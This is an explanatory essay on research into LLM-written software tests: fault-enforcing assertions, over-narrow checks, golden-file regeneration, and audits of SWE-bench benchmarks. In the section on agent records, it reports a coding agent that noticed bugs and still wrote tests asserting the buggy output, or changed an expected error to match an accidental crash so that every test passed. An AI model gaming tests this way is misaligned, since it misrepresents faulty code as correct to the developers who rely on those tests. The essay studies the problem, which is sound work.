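In the simplest such experiment, models judge tests instead of writing them. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models a Java method with its documentation and the rest of its class, along with a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. The method was either the original or a mutant, a copy with a small deliberate fault. The table covers only correct assertions, so a perfect model would have scored 100% in both columns.

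| Model | Accepted the correct assertion, shown correct code | Accepted the correct assertion, shown faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

Every model was less likely to accept a correct assertion when the code beside it was faulty. None of the models could run code, so the difference came only from reading it.

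The names in a test also affected the models' answers. A developer might call a test `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which describes the intended behaviour. When the researchers replaced such names with `test0` and the variable names with `var0`, `var1` and so on, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. Models therefore use such hints when they have them. These four models are old, though, and three of them judged even assertions about correct code poorly.

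### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) is the most direct test of the usual order of work, code first and tests second. The study used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three collections of Python problems, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each problem had a written description, a correct solution and a set of tests.

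The researchers first collected faulty programs of the kind that LLMs write. They had each model solve every task ten times and looked for solutions that gave a wrong answer on at least one of the collection's tests, leaving out those that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. For each task they then kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were hard to find.

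The models then wrote tests for these programs. A model could revise a test that did not compile, but not one that ran and failed. This removed step 5 of the loop, so any wrong expected value came from the model's first attempt. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing.

Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The next table shows each model's drop in detection, in percentage points, relative to the description alone. In the first column, the model received both the description and the code in a new session. In the second, the model wrote the tests at the end of a conversation in which it had already been asked for the program, and the researchers had replaced its answer with the faulty program. The last three columns show prompting methods meant to improve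 a model's reasoning.

| Model | Description and code | Conversation, code first | Summary of the code first | Reasoning before writing | Checking questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
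| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

In the first two columns, every model did about as badly when it only saw the faulty code as when the conversation presented that code as its own work. This suggests that the tests are worse because the model has seen the code, not because of the order of the two tasks or because the model favours its earlier answer. A model that wrote tests last, but in a new session with only the description, would presumably do as well as one that wrote them first.

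When the models had the description as well as the code, detection was only 1.9 points higher on average than with the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The models seem to have relied mostly on the code even when they had both. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which also studied faults in LLM-written code, reports some benefit from giving models a description of the intended behaviour, but not enough to make the tests reliable without a person checking them.

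The reasoning methods did not close the gap either. Asking a model to think carefully about what the code should do helps little if the model takes the answer from the code. Two of the five models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also used built-in reasoning throughout, and their losses were similar to the others'.

### Why the assertions are the likely cause

Neither the number of tests nor how much of the program they executed appears to explain why tests written from the description detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues checked both. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the checking questions and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Its tests covered 97.3% of lines when it had only the description and 97.5% when it also had the code.

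A third measure suggests that the problem lies in the assertions. The researchers counted a fault as triggered if a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs gave different results, whatever answer the test expected. For example, `total(50) == 55` triggers the shop's fault because the two versions differ at €50, but the test does not detect the fault because it expects the faulty result. Tests written from the description often had the lowest triggering rates, although they had the highest detection rates. Models that saw the code were at least as good at finding inputs that trigger the fault, but more often wrote tests that expected the wrong answer for them.

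This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not check the expected values one by one, but it fits the rest of the results well. On the MBPP tasks, even three deliberately weakened versions of each description led to detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher on average than the description and code together.

Even tests based on the description missed three quarters of the faults. Suppose again that code has a 0.6 chance of being correct, and that correct code always passes. A pass raises that probability to 0.67 if faulty code passes 75% of the time, and to 0.64 if it passes 86% of the time. A pass is weak evidence in both cases, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. Ordinary faults would probably be easier to detect in both conditions.

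The experiment also has no condition in which the models saw correct code. Perhaps seeing any code, right or wrong, makes a model rely less on the description. All five models were small or inexpensive, and the problems were short and self-contained.

### Larger models and real faults

Both gaps are smaller in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). The study tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 318 Java methods with real faults from Defects4J, the collection that includes the faulty `StringUtils.equals`. Each model wrote tests for each method twice, once from the faulty version and once from the developers' corrected version, with otherwise identical prompts.

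The faulty versions led to significantly more tests that enforced the fault and fewer that revealed it. Since both prompts contained code, the fault must account for the difference. The effect also appeared in pipelines with several rounds of feedback.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in the probabilities that LLMs assign to text, comparing the probabilities of two candidate tests. When the prompt contained faulty code, the probabilities shifted towards the test that asserted the faulty behaviour. Fault-enforcing tests therefore don't result only from chance in which words the model picks.

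Their study also found that some estimates of this problem are too high because earlier researchers counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided. A faulty program usually gives the right answer on most inputs, and most of the passing tests also passed on the corrected version. For example, a test that expects `total(20)` to be 25 passes on the shop's faulty code, but 25 is also the correct answer, so the test is weak rather than fault-enforcing.

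Capable models can find faults when asked to. *VIBEPASS* (2026) gave 12 models faulty programs and told them that each contained a fault. On average, they produced a test that exposed the fault 61.3% of the time. In a harder version, the models first had to decide whether the program was correct. For programs they correctly judged faulty, being told about the fault in advance improved the results of only six models. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, apparently needed only to notice the fault themselves.

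Comparing the 61% with the 14% doesn't measure progress, because the programs and the requests both differ. A request to expose a fault implies that the code has one, while a model asked for "unit tests" may treat the code as correct. Still, the contrast suggests that an inability to find the right answer doesn't fully explain fault-enforcing tests.

Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, give a more favourable example. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write tests for 29 real faults in Python projects and gave it background material including the correction and a description of the fault. The model's tests detected 20 of the 29 faults, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five. The researchers point out that the comparison is unfair because the people had written general tests without knowing about the fault. The model had also seen the corrected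 lines, so it did not have to find the faults itself. A model that copies its expected values from the code will write good tests if that code is correct.

### Faults preserved in regression tests

These experiments examine a test when the model first writes it. But projects keep tests for years, and a fault-enforcing test does most of its harm later, when somebody tries to repair the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests over time in three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

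The researchers took 145 accepted pull requests and made 60,780 mutants of the code involved, for example by changing a number or reversing a comparison. They discarded mutants that the project's own tests caught, because a developer would have noticed those. They also discarded any mutant that an LLM could not expose in eight attempts, since it might not differ from the original in any way that matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines in the faulty versions, without seeing the correct code.

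| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Tests classified | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact rates are uncertain because they varied greatly between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for fault-enforcing tests runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But fault-enforcing tests were more common in all three projects, and in each project the confidence intervals for the two classes don't overlap.

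Existing generators would have kept only the tests that passed on the faulty code. Of those tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing.

The same figures show why the makers of these tools discard failing tests. Of the tests that still failed after six turns, only about one in nine revealed a fault. The others also failed on the correct code. The code being tested always contained a fault, but in ordinary code many functions have none, so an even larger share of failures would be false alarms. Discarding them saves developers a lot of work.

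In one example, from SciPy's pull request 20284, a function checked whether the caller had omitted an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the best value. The injected fault reversed this check, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the default call raises an error. A reviewer could mistake this for a careful test of error handling unless they asked why a function should fail on its own default settings.

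Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Many functions are supposed to reject bad input, so an unintended error is easy to mistake for a deliberate one. This only partly explains why fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones. Without the tests that expected errors, they were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common.

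### What happens to fault-enforcing tests later

To see whether ordinary development would get rid of these tests, the researchers tracked 2,480 of the faults and their tests through the later pull requests in their sample. At each one, they put the same fault into the updated code and ran the test again. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. Almost all the others left the study because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect the fault.

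The projects' own tests gave limited protection. A developer-written test later failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. In a separate simulation, the researchers let as many as 24 faults build up in one codebase. The extra faults almost never affected a test that enforced another fault.

The researchers put the fault back each time, so nobody had a chance to repair it. These survival rates therefore show that unrelated changes rarely expose a fault-enforcing test, not that real faults last this long. In a real project, a user might report the fault within a week, and a developer would then correct it. The median follow-up was also only four to nine months, depending on the project.

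The study has two further limits. Its faults were artificial, and many of those the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic, so the model might reveal fewer real faults. It also used a single small model. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models would follow the instruction to produce passing tests more faithfully, which could make the problem worse, but they did not test this. A stronger model might just as well notice that something is wrong.

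### When the agent notices the fault

An agent can notice a fault and still write a test that treats it as correct. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests for 225 projects. The records include the agent's notes on its reasoning, which sometimes show where an expected value came from. In 75 runs (11.1%), the final tests contained an expectation that the agent had formed badly. In some cases, the agent wrote tests that required behaviour it had recognised as wrong. In others, it accepted whatever the program did with bad input, or weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property.

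The clearest case comes from geometer, a Python library for geometry. Its formula for the area of a circle gives 2π*r*² instead of π*r*². The agent noticed this and described it as a "known issue". A circle of radius 2 has an area of 4π, but the finished test was:

```python
assert CircularCurve(radius=2).area == pytest.approx(8 * np.pi)
```

All 104 tests in that run passed. A later reader could not tell from this assertion that its author knew the number was wrong. The test is also strong by the usual measures, since it fails on a stub and would fail after most small changes to the formula, including the change that corrects it.

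The second case shows step 5 of the loop at work. The library pyflwdir has a function that estimates the depth of a river. If the caller leaves out certain inputs, the function should stop with a `ValueError` that names them, and its code contains a check for this. The agent wrote a test that expected that error. But by the time the check ran, the missing inputs had become arrays containing `None`, so the check did not catch them. The function carried on and crashed with a `TypeError` when it tried to subtract one `None` from another. The agent then changed its test:

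```python
# First draft
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match='"zs" and "rivdst"'):
    flw.river_depth(q, width)

# Final version
with pytest.raises(TypeError, match="unsupported operand"):
    flw.river_depth(q, width)
```

The agent's first draft of the test exposed what looks like a real fault in a published library. The final version passes only if the code crashes accidentally with the exact same message, so it would fail if the maintainers repaired the check. The library's documentation doesn't specify which error a caller should expect, so the evidence for the intended behaviour is the check itself, which the agent had read correctly when it wrote the first draft.

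The agent's instructions partly explain this. The agent could not change the code and had to finish with every test passing, so it could not keep an assertion for 4π. It could still have left the area out of the tests or written a comment beside the number. A developer who only wanted to detect future changes might even accept 8π if somebody had marked it as a known fault.

The 11.1% is a share of runs, not of tests, and one run could contain a hundred tests. It includes only cases that left visible evidence in the record, so the true share of runs with at least one test that enforces a fault could be higher. If the agent worked out an expected value from faulty code without noticing the fault, its notes would contain nothing unusual. The records come from a single model and agent, so they don't show how often others do this.

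### The effect of a warning

Pasternak and colleagues then tried a longer prompt on 41 of the projects. In it, they told the agent to take expected results from a stated requirement, a general rule or an independent calculation, and not to change them just to match the output. They also told the agent to list all the source files, measure test coverage, and add tests for important parts it had missed.

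| | Standard prompt | Prompt with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.2% | 96.4% |
| Mutation score | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Vacuous tests | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The improvements are small, and the instruction to measure coverage could account for most of them. More importantly, none of these measures shows whether the expected values were right. A test that expects 8π raises the mutation score as much as a correct test would. The comparison does not include a new count of badly formed expectations, which would show whether the warning worked. It also compares only one run with the new prompt to the average of three runs with the old one.

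### Tests that match a remembered program

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) found many cases in which models did not follow the code in front of them closely enough, whereas the evidence so far suggests that they follow it too closely. They took short Java and Python programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and asked eight models to write tests for them. For each model they kept 100 programs on which all its tests passed. They then made one small change to a program's behaviour and asked the model, in a new session, to write tests for the changed version.

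One program reads a number *n*, then *n* pieces of text, and prints how many distinct pieces there are. The researchers changed the loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so the program ignored the last piece. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different pieces of text and expected the answer 10. The changed program prints 9. The prompt did not give 10 as the correct answer, and the session had no record of the original program.

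Across all the changes to behaviour, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed on the changed programs. The researchers ran the failing tests on the original programs, where 23,737 of them (99%) passed while executing the lines that had changed. Nearly all the failures therefore came from tests that matched the old program's behaviour, not from random mistakes.

Haroon and colleagues assume that a developer intended each change, so they count these tests as failures. If the changes had been accidents, the same tests would have revealed faults. For example, if a shop's code had mistakenly stopped counting the last item in every order, a test that expected 10 would have caught the mistake. Counted this way, about 20% of the tests in this experiment would have revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues found only 2.4% to 4.8%, but the two figures aren't comparable, since one comes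 from short programs for well-known problems and the other from large libraries, where the generator also kept revising its tests. Both results still show that a model doesn't always adopt the behaviour of the code it reads.

The other 95,186 tests passed on the changed programs. Some must have been too weak to detect the change, and others may have recorded the new behaviour as correct. The researchers did not run these tests on the original programs, so we can't tell from their results whether models followed the code more often than they departed from it.

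Haroon and colleagues argue that the models were reproducing programs from their training, which is plausible because the collection is public. But a careful reader who had never seen the original might also expect 10, because a program that asks for *n* pieces of text and then ignores one of them looks wrong. Or the models may have overlooked a change of two characters. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with programs too new or too private to have been in the training data.

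Another of their results doesn't fit the memory explanation well. The researchers also made changes that had no effect on behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch. Remembering the original program should have helped, since its outputs were still correct, yet the average share of tests that passed fell from 100% to 79%. Some failures must therefore come from confusion about the code rather than memory of the original.

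After changes to the code's behaviour, 82.9% of GPT-5 Mini's tests passed, compared with 56.2% of GPT-5.2's and 40.7% of those by Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model. Tests from newer or larger models did not always match the code more closely. Whether a lower pass rate is a weakness depends on whether the change was a mistake.

Codex's records contain more direct signs of memory. Pasternak and colleagues had renamed parts of each project to make it harder to recognise. Yet before opening any of the code or tests for pycasbin, a library that controls access to data, Codex wrote that it could draw on what it knew about the library's tests. The researchers did not examine whether such knowledge made the tests it wrote better or worse.

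A model can recall an expected value from memory, independently of the code under test, which is what a test needs to reveal a fault. But this works only for programs that resemble ones the model has seen. The model can remember how to count different pieces of text or find the area of a circle, but not whether a particular shop charges for delivery on an order of exactly €50.

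## Checks fitted too closely to one solution

A fault-enforcing test rejects correct code because its expected value is wrong. A test can also reject correct code when its expected value is right. Suppose the online shop's rule for receipts says only that they must show the amount to pay, and the code prints "Goods €20, total €25". An author who copies that text into a test writes:

```python
assert receipt(20) == "Goods €20, total €25"
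```

Another programmer's version might print "To pay: €25", which follows the rule but fails the test. The test is an over-narrow check because it rejects correct solutions that differ only in details the specification leaves open.

### The opposite error from a test that cannot fail

An over-narrow check may reject every faulty program, but it also rejects many correct ones. In the terms of Barr and colleagues' survey, such a check is sound but not complete, provided its expected value is right. A test that cannot fail is complete but not sound, because it accepts every program, including the faulty ones.

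Programmers at Google use the terms "fidelity" and "resilience" to describe good tests. Martin (2014), in *Testing on the Toilet*, a series of one-page guides for engineers to hang up in their offices, says that a test has fidelity if it fails when the code is broken. The rest of the guide, reproduced by hanfak in *Testing Good Practice*, says that a test should also be resilient, meaning that it should not fail when the code has no defect. An empty test is highly resilient but catches no faults, and it is hard to write a test that is both resilient and sensitive to faults.

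An over-narrow check mainly weakens the evidence from a failure. Suppose again that a developer gives a program a 0.6 chance of being correct. Correct programs pass an over-narrow test only 30% of the time, because most of them differ from the original in some detail, and faulty programs pass 5% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the program is correct is

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.42 / 0.80 ≈ 0.53

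A failure on the better of the two ordinary tests discussed earlier lowered the probability of correctness to 0.09. A pass on the over-narrow test is still good evidence, and raises that probability to 0.90. But a pass is evidence only for programs that did not supply the test's expected output, because the program that supplied it passes whether right or wrong.

A single assertion can make both errors. The shop's code wrongly charges for delivery on a €50 order, so a test copied from its receipt would expect "Goods €50, total €55". That test accepts the wrong total and rejects every correct receipt, however it is worded.

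### Wording, order and private names

Error messages are an easy place to demand too much. If the shop's rule says that a negative order must raise a `ValueError`, this test goes further than the rule:

```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="goods must not be negative, got -5"):
    total(-5)
```

A version whose message reads "negative order: -5" would fail the test. Removing the `match` text fixes that, but the test could then pass for an unrelated reason, because Python also raises a `ValueError` when it cannot convert text to a number. The wording also sometimes matters, for instance if another program searches for it.

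Order causes similar trouble. Suppose a function must return all the orders that qualify for free delivery, and the rule doesn't say in which order:

```python
assert free_orders([80, 20, 60]) == [80, 60]
```

A version that returns `[60, 80]` is correct but fails the test. A test that sorted the result before comparing it would accept both versions. A test that converted the result to a set would too, but would also accept `[60, 60, 80]`, because a set ignores duplicates.

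Tests can also depend on the names of internal functions. In Python, a leading underscore marks a function as private, so other code shouldn't rely on it. If a test file imports `_add_charge` from the shop's code and somebody later moves that calculation into `total`, the import fails. None of the tests in the file can then run, even those unrelated to delivery charges.

### Change-detector tests

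Some tests check which functions the code calls instead of what it produces. Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, has an example about sorting numbers. Translated into Python, it is:

```python
quicksort, bubble_sort = Mock(), Mock()
NumberSorter(quicksort, bubble_sort).sort_numbers([3, 1, 2])
quicksort.sort.assert_called_once_with([3, 1, 2])
```

Quicksort and bubble sort are two methods of sorting a list. The test passes even though its mocks don't sort anything. It fails if `NumberSorter` uses bubble sort, even if the real bubble sort would have returned the right list. The chapter recommends checking that the result is `[1, 2, 3]`, whichever method produced it.

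Some Google engineers jokingly call tests like this change-detector tests, because they fail after any change to the code, even one that doesn't affect its behaviour. Alex Eagle's 2015 post in Google Testing Blog's *Testing on the Toilet* calls them harmful. In the text that hanfak reproduces, Eagle starts with an absurd example, a test that contains an exact copy of the code. A correct program and an incorrect one are equally likely to pass it, so a pass is no evidence that the program is correct (a likelihood ratio of 1). Eagle concludes that change detectors have negative value, since they catch no defects and take work to maintain.

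That goes slightly too far, because the sorting test would catch a programmer who accidentally deleted the call to quicksort. A reader of the Google Testing Blog also objected that in systems built from many services, checking calls may be the quickest way to gain confidence that one part passes its result to the next. Another reader replied that with every part mocked, the test would still pass even if someone completely changed one part and broke the whole process. Both are right, because such a test, like a mock echo, checks only the calls between the parts.

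Checking calls makes sense when the calls themselves matter. Abseil gives the example of a cache, which stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to read them from the database again. A test can reasonably require that the program read the database at most once, because the cache's purpose is to avoid repeated reads.

Even then, the test may fit only one solution. *Merged, Not Measured*, the September 2026 study of agents' fixes for slow code, describes a case in GitButler, a tool for managing changes to code. Its page of branches looked up the user's name and email address separately for every branch. Copilot added a new caching service and a test that requested the name from the service twice and checked that only one real lookup occurred. The maintainer rejected the change because the project already had a cache that might do the job. *Merged, Not Measured* points out that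 the test never displayed a list of branches, so it could not show that the page made fewer lookups. The test also could not have been used to check the maintainer's alternative, which would not have contained Copilot's new service.

Tests that are too narrow waste more time as a project grows. According to Abseil, one large change at Google can trigger hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small percentage of false failures wastes a lot of time. Coding agents can update such tests quickly, which reduces the wasted time. But a developer who expects most failures to be false, or an agent that has updated fifty tests in the same way, may also change the one test that found a real bug so that it passes.

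### Snapshots and golden files

A snapshot test compares a program's whole output with a stored copy, often called a golden file. This is convenient for output that would take many assertions to describe, such as a web page or a compiler's translation of a program. But every character in the file becomes a requirement, including spacing, order and internal names that nobody chose on purpose.

When the output changes for a good reason, developers usually regenerate the file with one command. Let *P* be the old program, *P*′ the new one and *x* the test's input. The process is:

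1. The golden file contains *P*(*x*).
2. After the change, the test compares *P*′(*x*) with *P*(*x*) and fails if they differ.
3. The developer or agent regenerates the file, which now contains *P*′(*x*).
4. The test compares *P*′(*x*) with itself and passes.

Step 4 succeeds for any new program whose output is the same each time it runs, so the pass is no evidence that the change was right. The useful information is in the difference between the old file and the new one, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

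Most of the golden files that Codex regenerated while fixing slow code belong to Mochi, a programming language. *Merged, Not Measured* counts 44 Mochi fixes among the 70 in which Codex adapted existing tests. These figures therefore reflect how one project stores its expected outputs more than how Codex treats tests in general.

In pull request 2754, Codex gave Mochi's virtual machine separate instructions for adding whole numbers and adding decimals. Its only change to the tests was in six golden files, where `Add` became `AddInt`. Regenerating these files was reasonable, since the purpose of the change was to produce new instructions. The new files confirm that Mochi produces those instructions, but no test measured whether the instructions made programs faster.

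Even when a change is meant to alter the output, regenerating the expected output is proper only if every difference follows from the purpose of the change. A reviewer can check this by working out what should change before opening the new files. In the Mochi example, `AddInt` should appear only where a program adds whole numbers. If it also appeared where a program added decimals, the regenerated test would pass, but the difference would reveal a fault. The reviewer should also look for files that should have changed but did not.

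Reading the differences doesn't reveal old faults. Suppose the shop decides to print "€25.00" instead of "€25", and an agent regenerates the golden files for forty receipts. If the agent has also changed a delivery charge by accident, a careful reviewer will see that some amounts have changed, not just their format. But the faulty receipt for €50 will change from "€55" to "€55.00", as the reviewer expects. To notice the fault, the reviewer has to compare the total with the shop's rule.

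Golden files also cover only the inputs that someone stored. Another accepted fix in Mochi, pull request 3945, made the compiler produce text instead of a number for a certain kind of join between two tables. None of the tests in the pull request used such an input. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that 14 of 30 accepted fixes changed behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, all on inputs that the fixes' own tests missed. The researchers chose these 30 partly because they were practical to rerun, so 14 in 30 is not an estimate for all accepted fixes. But these cases show that a reviewer who reads every changed line of a golden file can still miss a serious fault.

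### The SWE-bench audits

A test can be too narrow even when its author never sees the output it judges. SWE-bench, the best-studied case, uses resolved problem reports from 12 Python projects, each paired with the human-written change that fixed the problem. A model gets the report and the old code and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. That fix must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as regression tests for the rest of the program.

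The tests that detect the repair came with the human fix, long before the model wrote its patch, so nobody fitted them to the model's output. But they were written to check that particular fix, and they often require details of it that the problem report doesn't mention.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many defects had survived this review. Its audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any defect they reported.

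| Defect | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| "Wide" tests, which check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other defects | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

Both narrow and wide tests reject fixes that do everything the description asks for, so "wide" here doesn't mean that a test accepts too much.

One narrow test is for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The report was a request for a diagram generator to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The function's name doesn't appear in the report, so a model can solve the problem another way and fail before any test in the file runs.

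A wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A human-written change fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value. The description given to models covers only one of them, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them, or 59.4%, defective. That rate may not hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a capable model often failed, and defective tests are a common reason for such failures. The 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 were not audited.

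Tests that are too narrow also reward models for remembering the human solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new `edit_only` option in Django, a system for building websites, although the description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option with this name in about version 4.1. A model that did not remember this could have written a good fix and still failed the tests.

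### Tests that also accept wrong patches

The same collection also has tests that accept incorrect patches. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests and used an LLM-based method to add more tests. It also cites two earlier studies in which researchers read patches that had passed and found some of them incorrect.

Adding tests can make the problem of over-narrow tests worse, because a SWE-bench solution has to pass all of them. If each of 20 tests independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a correct solution over an unspecified detail, a correct solution has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing all 20. New tests need to check more of the required behaviour without adding requirements.

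After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The defects included overly strict tests, missing requirements, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The human engineers chose this last defect as the most common problem for 9.4% of the collection, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

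The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole collection. Some of those passes may come from tests that are too easy, and others from lucky guesses or memorized human solutions. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

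### Removing demands that the task does not support

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, September 2026) builds training tasks for coding agents. It takes the tests' expected values from existing code but tries to avoid over-narrow checks. An agent earns a reward of 1 if its solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails, so an over-narrow check would teach the agent that a correct solution is wrong.

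For each task, an AI agent chooses a function of an existing program, removes the code behind it, and writes a description of what the missing code should do. The original program serves as the reference version. The tests then take shape as follows:

1. An agent chooses inputs based on the description, runs the reference version on them and records the results.
2. Where the description fixes the result, the test expects the recorded value. Where it leaves something open, the test checks only what the description requires. For example, it can require a certain type of error without fixing the message.
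3. An agent reviews every assertion for demands that the description doesn't support, such as exact wording, accidental ordering or internal structure, and replaces them with checks of behaviour.
4. If an assertion depends on a private name and no check of behaviour can replace it, the task is dropped.
5. The revised tests run on the reference version again, to confirm that it still passes.

Later checks look for tests that pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent compares its own judgement of each solution with the test result. The researchers reject the task if this reveals defective tests. A strong model then attempts each remaining task several times, and the researchers keep only tasks with at least one success and one failure. This removes tasks whose tests reject everything except the original code, but it may keep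 tasks whose tests reject only half of the correct solutions.

The method produced 5,545 training tasks. An agent trained on them outscored one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks by 0.59 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.59 on DeepSWE, another collection of repair jobs. This supports the filtering as a whole, but it doesn't show how much removing unsupported demands helped, because the unfiltered tasks lacked several other safeguards, including the removal of leftover files that could give away the solution. Ye and colleagues also don't list the review of assertions among the steps they left out from the unfiltered set.

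The review can make a test fairer to other correct solutions, but it can't correct a wrong reference version. If the shop's faulty code were the reference, `total(50)` would return 55. An agent writes the description from the same code, so it might write that orders up to and including €50 pay for delivery. The description, the reference version and the test would then all match, and every later check would treat 55 as correct.

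If the agent instead wrote that orders of €50 or more go free, the description would contradict the recorded value. The reviewing agent could notice this when a solution returned 50 and failed, and the task would be rejected. But the reviewing agent also sees the reference version while it judges, and models that read faulty code are more likely to accept that code's answers. Correcting the expected value to 50 wouldn't make the task valid, because the reference version has to pass every test and would fail the corrected one.

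A consistent mistake like this may do little harm in training, because an agent that follows a description with an odd delivery rule still gets practice at following descriptions. But in the shop's own use, the same test would reject a program that corrected the overcharge and accept any program that makes the same mistake, however differently it is written.

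## When revising criteria after seeing outputs is justified

Developers usually discover that a check is too narrow when it rejects a good solution. If they could never change a criterion after seeing an output, they would have to keep the bad check and ignore most bug reports, since a report like Daniel Trebbien's about `StringUtils.equals` adds a requirement that nobody had tested when the code was written.

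Sometimes there is no earlier criterion. Many old programs have no specification, so a programmer who takes one over can only start from what it does. People also learn what they want by looking at attempts. Someone who asks for a meeting summary may realise only after reading it that it should list who agreed to do what. A criterion written after seeing the output can therefore be right, but passing it may still be weak evidence that the output is good.

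### Characterization tests

Michael Feathers, in the 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, describes a kind of test that takes its expected values from the code on purpose. Feathers calls it a characterization test. For the shop's `total` function, a programmer would write one as follows:

1. Call the function in a test with an assertion that will probably fail, such as `total(50) == 0`.
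2. Run the test and read the actual result, 55, in the error message.
3. Change the expected value to 55, so that the test passes.

A characterization test records the present behaviour of code so that a programmer can change the code safely. Its author doesn't claim that the behaviour is correct. An agent that changes a failing test to match the output does almost the same thing, except that it presents the behaviour as correct.

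Suppose a programmer wants to reorganise `total` before adding deliveries abroad. The test with 55 fails if the reorganisation accidentally changes the price of a €50 order. The test is useful even though 55 is wrong, because correcting the price is a separate decision. The shop may owe refunds, and its accounting program may rely on the current figures. Feathers advises programmers who suspect a fault to mark the test as suspicious and find out quickly whether the behaviour is a bug.

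```python
def test_present_price_at_50():
    # Records present behaviour. The shop's rule says 50.
    assert total(50) == 55
```

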